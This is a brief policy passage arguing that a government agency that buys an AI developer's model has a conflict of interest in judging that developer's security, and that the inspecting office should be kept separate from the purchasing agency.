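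Buying a developer's model also gives the government a conflict of interest. An agency that depends on the model may overlook a failed inspection to avoid losing the service. The office that judges the developer's security should therefore be separate from the agency that buys the model.
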